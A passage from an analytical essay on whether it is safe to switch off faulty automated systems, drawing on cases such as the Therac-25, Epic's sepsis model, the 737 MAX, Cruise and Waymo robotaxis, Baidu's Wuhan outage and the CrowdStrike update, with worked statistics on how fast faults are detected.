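Each failure was local, and people eventually corrected it. Some clinics acted quickly. Hamilton, for example, withdrew its machine three days after the overdose. But a clinic could judge only its own machine, and US law did not require hospitals to report such injuries to the manufacturer or the FDA until 1990. Leveson and Turner cite government auditors' estimate that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

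The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using the machine, but it never hurt anyone because hardware circuits kept the beam off. The centre's physicist linked the blown fuses to the error only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas. Collecting reports of minor faults like these might have exposed the error earlier. The comparison also supports Leveson's systems approach to safety, since the same faulty code killed patients only in the machine that lacked the protective hardware.

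### A warning tool that missed most cases

Doctors could see that a burn through a patient's body was abnormal, even if they could not explain it, but when a program fails to raise an alarm, the patient just appears to have become ill.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted this model, the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

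Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. For a randomly chosen pair of stays, one with sepsis and one without, the model gave the stay with sepsis the higher score 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time, and Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent.

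At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that the threshold was low, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study linking its tool to a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A low threshold explains the false alarms but makes the missed cases look worse, because a higher one would have missed even more. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction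 tool less accurate than claimed*, a leader of the Michigan study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Poor results also appeared outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 920,000 patients or hospital stays and found an overall figure of 65 per cent on the same measure, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

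None of this shows that the model killed anyone. Doctors still looked for sepsis themselves, and a missed alert harms a patient only if doctors watch less closely because they trust the tool or are too busy with false alarms. But hospitals used the model for about three years before the Michigan test appeared, and they could not have told from their own death rates during that time whether it was helping.

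Epic says it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before that test appeared, and released it in August 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Epic adopted the current international definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. The original model had also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

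*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The model ranked patients correctly between 82 and 92 per cent of the time and beat the original at every site. When set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, it was correct for 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged. These figures exclude the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases in which the patient became septic within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

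The repair therefore worked, but not every customer had adopted it. In August 2025, three years after the release, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Unlike Waymo, which could update its own cars, Epic had to wait for each customer to decide to switch.

### Recalls and injury reports

The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. It cleared most of them because they resemble an existing product, without a prospective test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the devices it examined. Early use is therefore the main test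 for many devices, which is acceptable only if someone monitors the results.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Manufacturers began 43 per cent of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared in the same way. In November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The count excludes the many repairs that manufacturers made through software updates and did not label as recalls.

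Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled at least once. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. This figure does not measure detection lag, which starts with the first harm, and it covers only faults that somebody found. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one.

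A low recall rate could mean that the devices are safe or that nobody is noticing their faults. Ren and colleagues' data give some reason to worry that faults are going unnoticed. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in either the FDA's database of adverse events or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Someone who relied on the public reports they found would have had no warning of problems with about half of the devices. However, the manufacturers may have found those problems in their own tests, and the search by name may have missed some reports.

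Injury reports are just as hard to interpret when there are many of them. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, which helps surgeons track their instruments during sinus operations. In the about three years TruDi had already been on sale, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation.

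In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that TruDi was arguably safer before the AI was added. Reuters could not verify the allegations and notes that FDA device reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*). Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong (Gizmodo, *The Last Person You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*).

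Integra is right about the limits of what the reports can prove. They rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons were performing nine times as many operations with TruDi, the rate per operation would not have changed, and publicity about AI may also have led more people to report problems. But the same lack of information prevents Integra from showing that the system is safe. The FDA also has fewer people to investigate. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* repeats insiders' accounts that 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA division have left or lost their jobs.

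### How many patients it takes to see a fault

Surgeons sometimes damage an artery or puncture the skull base even when they don't use AI. Showing that a device is at fault therefore requires showing that these injuries have become more common, which takes a large number of patients.

Suppose a complication normally strikes 2 per cent of patients, and a fault raises this to 3 per cent. A hospital compares its results with the normal rate, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault. The standard formula gives the number of patients it needs:

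n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400.

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance. By the time the hospital has treated 1,400 patients, it should have seen about 42 complications instead of 28, so the fault has harmed about 14 extra people.

Now suppose that 100 hospitals use the device and each examines only its own records. If each has to treat 1,400 patients before it notices the fault, the fault harms about 1,400 extra people across all the hospitals. If they pool their records, they need 1,400 patients between them, or 14 per hospital, and the fault harms about 14 extra people. At 700 operations a year each, one hospital would take two years to treat 1,400 patients, and all 100 together would take about a week.

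A smaller fault does more total harm before anyone can detect it:

| Complication rate with the fault | Patients needed | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 390 | 8 |
| 3 per cent | 1,400 | 14 |
| 2.5 per cent | 5,200 | 26 |

Halving the increase in the rate of harm roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to reveal it, so roughly twice as many are harmed before anyone can detect it. At the opposite extreme, burns like those the Therac-25 caused hardly ever occur in normal treatment, so two or three should have been enough to alert anyone who saw them together. Pooling reports would have helped there too, because the first three patients were in three different hospitals.

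The calculation assumes that the hospitals know the normal rate exactly and that their patients have not become sicker. It also treats the hospitals as more isolated than they need to be. After 350 patients each, chance variation around the higher rate would give more than a third of the 100 hospitals an alarming result, compared with about five if the device were sound. But a single hospital could not tell whether its own alarm was false. Somebody would have to count the alarms across hospitals, which is a simple form of pooling, and by then the fault would have harmed about 350 extra people.

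Pooling can hide a fault confined to one hospital. If only one of the 100 hospitals had the faulty device, the combined rate would rise from 2 to 2.01 per cent, and nobody would notice the difference. An analyst therefore has to compare hospitals as well as pool their results.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation keeps far better records than medicine, and one bad crash leads to a full investigation. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that people can learn of a dangerous fault fairly quickly and still leave the aircraft in service.

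The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual. On 28 October 2018, a false reading activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. The airline flew the same aircraft the next morning with another crew. They did not find that remedy in time, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

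Within about ten days, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that a bad sensor reading could make the aircraft push its own nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling this to their flight manuals. Boeing started work on a software change. In the meantime, the FAA chose to let the aircraft keep flying, Boeing maintained it was safe, and airlines worldwide continued to use it.

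In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. They assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. By that estimate, Boeing probably had time to finish the software change before another crash. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later.

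The instructions issued after the Lion Air crash did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first, a false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer motor, as the instructions required, but could not raise the nose by hand at that speed and switched the power back on. All 157 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining 737 MAX aircraft the same day. China grounded the model on 11 March, and many other countries followed. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured President Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe, and the FAA did not ground it until 13 March. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020.

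A parked aircraft is very safe, so premise 3 was no obstacle, and regulators had the authority to ground the fleet. But a grounding would be expensive from the first day, while another crash was only a possibility, and the FAA thought instructions to pilots would make it unlikely. Boeing's direct costs alone from the long grounding that followed were an estimated $20 billion, which suggests there was strong pressure against grounding the fleet earlier.

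Regulators grounded the entire world fleet within a few days of the second crash and kept it grounded until Boeing had repaired it, and the fault caused no more crashes. Defenders of the offline argument can point to this, and it is a good record for correction once people decide to stop. But almost half of the 346 people killed in the two crashes died after the authorities already knew roughly what was wrong.

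### What would settle the matter

Nobody can yet say how often premise 1 holds for medical automation, because nobody systematically records when a fault began to cause harm. Mandatory pooled reporting would make it possible to find out. Hospitals would have to report injuries and near misses, such as the fuses that the Therac-20 blew, along with how many patients they treated with each device and which software version it was running. Researchers could then compare when harm began to rise with when someone recognised the fault. If the interval were short for most devices, the offline argument would be much stronger in medicine than it is today. Developers of AI agents would need to keep similar records, since several of the incidents of 2026 came to light only weeks or months after they began.

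Ren and colleagues recommend a unified surveillance system of this general kind. It would need a stricter test than the one in the example, because checking 1,357 devices with no fault, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, would raise about 68 false alarms per round. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand would leave one or two. Together, the 100 hospitals would then need about 3,300 patients to detect the rise from 2 to 3 per cent, which would still take less than three weeks. The fault would harm about 33 extra people in that time, instead of 14.

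The FAA already had an estimate of the 737 MAX's danger and judged it tolerable for the time being, so better records would not have grounded the plane. Regulators could instead decide in advance what evidence will halt a device's use, as stock exchanges decide what fall in prices will halt trading. To do this for medical devices, Lee and colleagues suggest granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer confirms that the device works. The manufacturer would then have to produce the evidence to keep selling its device, and an unsure regulator could let the clearance lapse.

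## Whether switching off is safe

Someone may be relying on a machine when a regulator withdraws it. Premise 3 of the offline argument, that the stopped state is safe, holds for some systems. A 737 MAX can safely stay on the ground for years, and if a hospital turns off its sepsis model, doctors go on looking for sepsis. The premise fails for other systems. The reactor at Three Mile Island needed cooling long after it had shut down, and a patient can die within minutes if a ventilator stops. Driverless cars fall between these extremes.

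### Where a driverless car can stop

SAE International's standard J3016 (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 4 car, which drives itself within a set area and never needs a passenger to take over, must reach that condition without help. It may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which can still be high if the car stops in the middle lane of a fast road.

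Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that stopping when a car can no longer resolve its uncertainty is an important safety feature. But she added that a stopped car can block a road for hours and keep out emergency vehicles. In June 2022, a self-driving car run by Cruise braked halfway through a left turn and stopped in the intersection. An oncoming Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were injured. Another time, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. Cummings warned that the public might reject the technology if a stopped car caused the death of someone on the way to hospital.

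Making the car pull over before it stops for good is an obvious improvement, but it requires the car to move again after something has gone wrong, when its model of its surroundings may be least reliable.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

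Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report the following month that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which it was programmed to get the car out of traffic. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. One of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

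California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented the technology's safety. The department also said Cruise had at first shown it the video only up to the initial stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars in the United States two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled the software in 950 of them. The corrected version keeps the car still after a crash of this kind. Cruise never rebuilt its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

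The rule that made the car pull over was a sensible way to avoid blocking roads, and pulling over would have been right after most minor side impacts. Cruise estimated that, without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a company could test for years without encountering one.

Premise 3 also covers two different acts, parking a whole fleet and stopping one car in the middle of a trip. Cruise could park its fleet with little danger to anyone because it could do so between trips. Stopping a car mid-trip, with incomplete information about what was beneath it, was harder to do safely.

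### The San Francisco power cut

Two years after Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, Waymo's cars in the same city stopped when they should have kept moving. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

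Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes ask Waymo's staff to confirm a choice, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, which is plausible, since police were directing traffic by hand at major junctions. The company doesn't report how many cars waited or for how long.

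A rise in requests can produce very long waits. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening the cars send five a minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an employee. Twice as many staff would prevent the queue, but half of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal evening.

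After the city asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It then brought them back to its depots in waves so they would not obstruct emergency vehicles. Service resumed the next day. The orderly shutdown of this large fleet depended on working communications and on cars that could still drive.

To prevent a repeat, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. The change removes a cause of delay but also some human checks. That may be worthwhile, since remote staff make mistakes too, such as the wrong answer about the Austin school bus a few weeks later. The fix was also specific to power cuts. The Star's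 *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting unexpected situations they had no script for.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people began calling the police to report that some had stopped in the road and would not move. At least 100 had stopped, several of them on ring roads, which in Chinese cities are often elevated and have no traffic lights. The doors opened, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, some passengers were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides.

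One passenger, Mr Lu, told Chinese reporters that he spent nearly two hours in a stopped car with lorries speeding past. Nobody answered the emergency button, and his calls through the back-seat screen kept getting cut off. At about 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but he stayed inside because he did not know where he could safely walk. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, which carries his account, says that the police and a driver from Baidu's service reached him about an hour later. Another passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, which may be realistic when one car breaks down but not when a hundred do.

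The police said that nobody was injured and gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause. Officials have published no fuller finding since. Press reports offer two incompatible explanations:

- Carscoops (2026), relaying Nikkei Asia, cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. It puts the number of cars at around 200 and says several collisions followed.
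- 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article written a hundred days after the event, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk stop. It also reports several rear-end collisions, by drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars in time.

Both explanations count against premise 3. On the first, people switched off a fleet that was driving normally, and switching it off was the failure. On the second, each car did what its designers intended in an emergency, but together the cars created a new emergency. Either way, the stop caused all the harm. The failure was still local, since nobody died and the harm was limited to passengers and other road users. But hitting a stationary car on a fast road can easily be fatal, so the absence of deaths was probably partly luck.

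Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, and NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* reported that a final report was due by the end of May. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). They still had not in early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that some cars had returned to Wuhan's outer districts. The same article reports that several Baidu cars stopped in the city's streets and held up traffic in July 2024. The service's terms of use, updated in August 2026, list network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

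### Rules on how to stop

The Chinese authorities nevertheless suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles. This prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Rival services kept running. The authorities resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

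A mandatory national standard followed, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety case as well as test the car. Work on the standard had begun in 2025, so the Wuhan incident did not prompt it, but the version its drafters completed in June covers a failure much like the one 凤凰网 describes. When communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must find a reasonable course of action with its own equipment.

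This makes the stop less dependent on a shared network, but it is difficult because a car sends a request for remote help when its onboard systems have not determined what to do.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company must pass the instruction on to its fleet within minutes. The law applies from July 2026. It would help a fire crew whose street is filling with robotaxis, but only if the cars can still receive instructions and move.

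### Implants that have to keep running

A car can stop in a car park, but switching off a pacemaker would leave some patients' hearts beating dangerously slowly or not at all. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an update to the firmware, or built-in software, of pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. The update corrected a security flaw that could have let somebody nearby change the pacing or run down the battery. About 465,000 people in the United States had one of these pacemakers, and the FDA knew of no patient harmed in this way.

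Doctors could leave the device alone, replace it surgically or update it. An update took about three minutes in a clinic, with a programming wand held over the patient's chest, and meanwhile the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. The FDA's notice gave the rates at which earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. Applied to every American patient, they suggest the following:

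| What goes wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161 per cent | about 750 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023 per cent | about 107 |
| The device stops working altogether | 0.003 per cent | about 14 |

Surgery would have been far worse. In the REPLACE registry, a study of American patients, Poole and colleagues (2010) found that about 4 per cent of those who had only the pulse generator replaced suffered a major complication within six months. At that rate, replacing every affected pacemaker would have caused about 18,600 major complications. This is a rough estimate because the registry also included implanted defibrillators, but it explains why the FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

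The choice between updating and waiting was closer. If an attack and a complete failure would harm a patient equally, the update makes sense only if the chance of an attack over the device's remaining life exceeds 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 33,000, and nobody knew that chance. The FDA told doctors and patients to discuss the update at the next regular visit. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for their heartbeat, it advised clinics to consider doing the update where temporary pacing equipment was at hand.

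The offline argument can still hold here with a small change, which is to treat a simpler mode of operation as the pacemaker's safe state. Engineers had built in such a mode, and the fault was correctable even though nobody could take the device offline. But the correction, unlike a recall of parked cars, carried a small risk of the failure that patients most feared.

### Doctors who have worked with AI

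If a hospital turns off a program that only gives advice, its doctors go back to treating patients without it. Whether that is safe depends on the doctors' skill, which may have changed since the hospital began using the program.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

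| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the marks on the screen become less attentive without them.

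Corley and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer appearing after a clear examination. If the same relation held when one doctor's rate changed, a six-point fall would mean roughly a fifth more of these cancers.

But the study did not assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so something else may have changed that winter. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that busier doctors might have been more tired. The study's figures give this some support, because even with AI's help, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided before it arrived. That difference is small enough to be chance.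 If it is real, tiredness or a healthier group of patients would explain it, but a loss of skill alone would not. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times.

The study is a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for a firm conclusion. If the loss is real, a hospital that turned off a faulty detection program would not return to its old standard of care. In the accounting used for the 500 clinics, the harm from stopping would have grown within months of the hospital adopting the program, and nobody would have noticed without measuring it.

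### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes part of premise 3 a legal duty. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can use a stop button or a similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the setting. Another article supports premise 2 by requiring organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

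These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets emergency care first, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

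Article 14 concerns the state of the machine. Under that standard, a colonoscopy program halts safely when its marks disappear from the screen, even if the doctor has become worse at spotting polyps without them. The Act mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust, so a hospital could have a compliant stop button but no good way of working after someone presses it.

### A tested fallback for each use

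The remedy is to require a fallback for every use in which a sudden stop would do serious harm. The fallback could be an older, simpler program, a set of fixed rules or trained people. A supplier that found its newest AI model unreliable at one kind of work could send that work to an earlier model and ask customers to have more staff monitor it until engineers fixed the fault. Hospitals already have a similar fallback for electricity. American safety codes require an emergency generator to take over within about ten seconds of a power cut, and hospitals run it under load for at least 30 minutes every month.

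A fallback is useful only if it does not have the same fault as the system it replaces. An earlier version of a program may well contain the same error, and at Knight Capital the danger came from the old code. A fallback must also be able to handle the scale and length of the failure. Waymo's remote staff were adequate for a few hesitant cars but not when a city's traffic lights went out. Hospitals keep paper forms for when a faulty update or ransomware disables their computers, but a ward that can work on paper for an afternoon may not be able to do so for a month.

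Practice also causes some mistakes. In the invented example of the clinics, stopping the program caused 500 wrong doses when staff were in practice and 5,000 when they were not. Suppose all 500 clinics work by hand one day a month to stay in practice, and each time one clinic in twenty gives an extra wrong dose. That adds 500 × 12 ÷ 20 = 300 wrong doses a year. Practice prevents 4,500 wrong doses each time somebody has to stop the program, so it is worthwhile if that happens more often than once in 15 years. If practice also made managers less afraid to stop the program, and they therefore stopped it sooner, it would be worthwhile even if stops were rarer. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of the staff's time.

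The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that practising without AI is enough to maintain skill. After doctors began using AI, they still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than one day a month, but their unaided detection rate fell. Either the fall had another cause, or people need more than regular practice, such as feedback on what they missed.

### Shutdown drills

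Companies and hospitals could test premise 3 by stopping their systems on purpose and publishing the results. A robotaxi company might cut the connection to 50 cars on quiet streets, with staff nearby, and record how many stopped in a traffic lane, how long the last one took to clear it and how quickly someone answered the passengers' calls. It would have to repeat the drill with more cars, because the delays in San Francisco and Wuhan appeared only when many cars needed help at once. A drill on public roads carries some risk, so the first drills should take place on a test track. If most fleets could clear the road within a few minutes without remote help, premise 3 would be fairly secure for driverless cars.

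The cleanest test for doctors would be to randomly assign some to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform unaided. Researchers would need about 825 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In practice they would need more, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Hospitals that already use AI could learn something sooner by turning it off for a random sample of examinations each month and tracking the detection rate.

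## Whether failures come one at a time and end when the fault is removed

A hospital that has practised working on paper can manage without its computers for a day, partly because it can send urgent patients to a neighbouring hospital whose computers still work. If both hospitals run the same software, the neighbour may have lost its computers too. Premise 6 of the offline argument excludes this case by assuming that failures come few at a time. If that premise is false, premises 4 and 5 also become doubtful, because withdrawing the cause may not end the harm and there may be too few people to repair everything.

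### A thousand hospitals

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals loses its computers on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals are down on a typical day, and 30 or more are down on the same day about once in 13,000 years. If every failure instead comes from one component that all the hospitals use, all 1,000 are down together on 1 per cent of days and none are down on the rest.

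Each hospital's own record looks the same whether failures are independent or shared, so a manager who looks only at that record has no reason to pay extra for independence. Her patients might notice the difference, though. If each of a city's four hospitals closes on 1% of days, independent failures would close all four on one day in 100 million, while a shared failure would close them all three or four times a year.

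Failures also take longer to repair when they happen together. Suppose the supplier's engineers can restore 50 hospitals by the end of each day. If ten hospitals fail in a day, the engineers restore them all that day. If all 1,000 fail at once, the last hospital waits 20 days, and the hospitals lose a total of 1,000 + 950 + 900 + … + 50 = 10,500 days of service, instead of the 1,000 they would lose if they failed ten a day. Sharing a component therefore lowers average reliability as well, even if the component fails no more often.

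Real hospitals share some components but not others. If only a tenth of the failures had a shared cause, most days would look much as before, with about nine hospitals down, but all 1,000 would fail together roughly every three years. Someone who kept careful records for two years would have about an even chance of never seeing this.

### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Falcon's Windows users a routine file of new patterns to look for, and their machines began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

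CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of pattern, introduced in February, that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied values for only 20. At first the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The test cases all used a wildcard there, and CrowdStrike had already sent out four of these patterns without trouble. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in the last field. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. The software that checked files before release missed the problem because it had also been written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

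CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This was much faster than the response in the Therac-25 case, and it protected machines that had not yet received the file, but it did not help those that had. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), Falcon writes such files to the computer's disk. Its driver also loads early in start-up, so an affected machine typically crashed each time it restarted, before it could download the correction. Somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file, often in person.

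CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent is close to a full recovery. But these figures cover only computers, and a hospital may still have days of paper notes to type in after all its computers are running.

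Premise 4 failed here because stopping the update kept the harm from spreading but did not repair the machines already affected. Premise 5 held, though the repair was slow. An IT worker could repair one machine in minutes, but if each took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need more than two million hours of work, or over a thousand people working for a year. Companies finished faster because many people worked at once and some found ways to automate the repair. The repair also worked as intended, unlike Knight Capital's.

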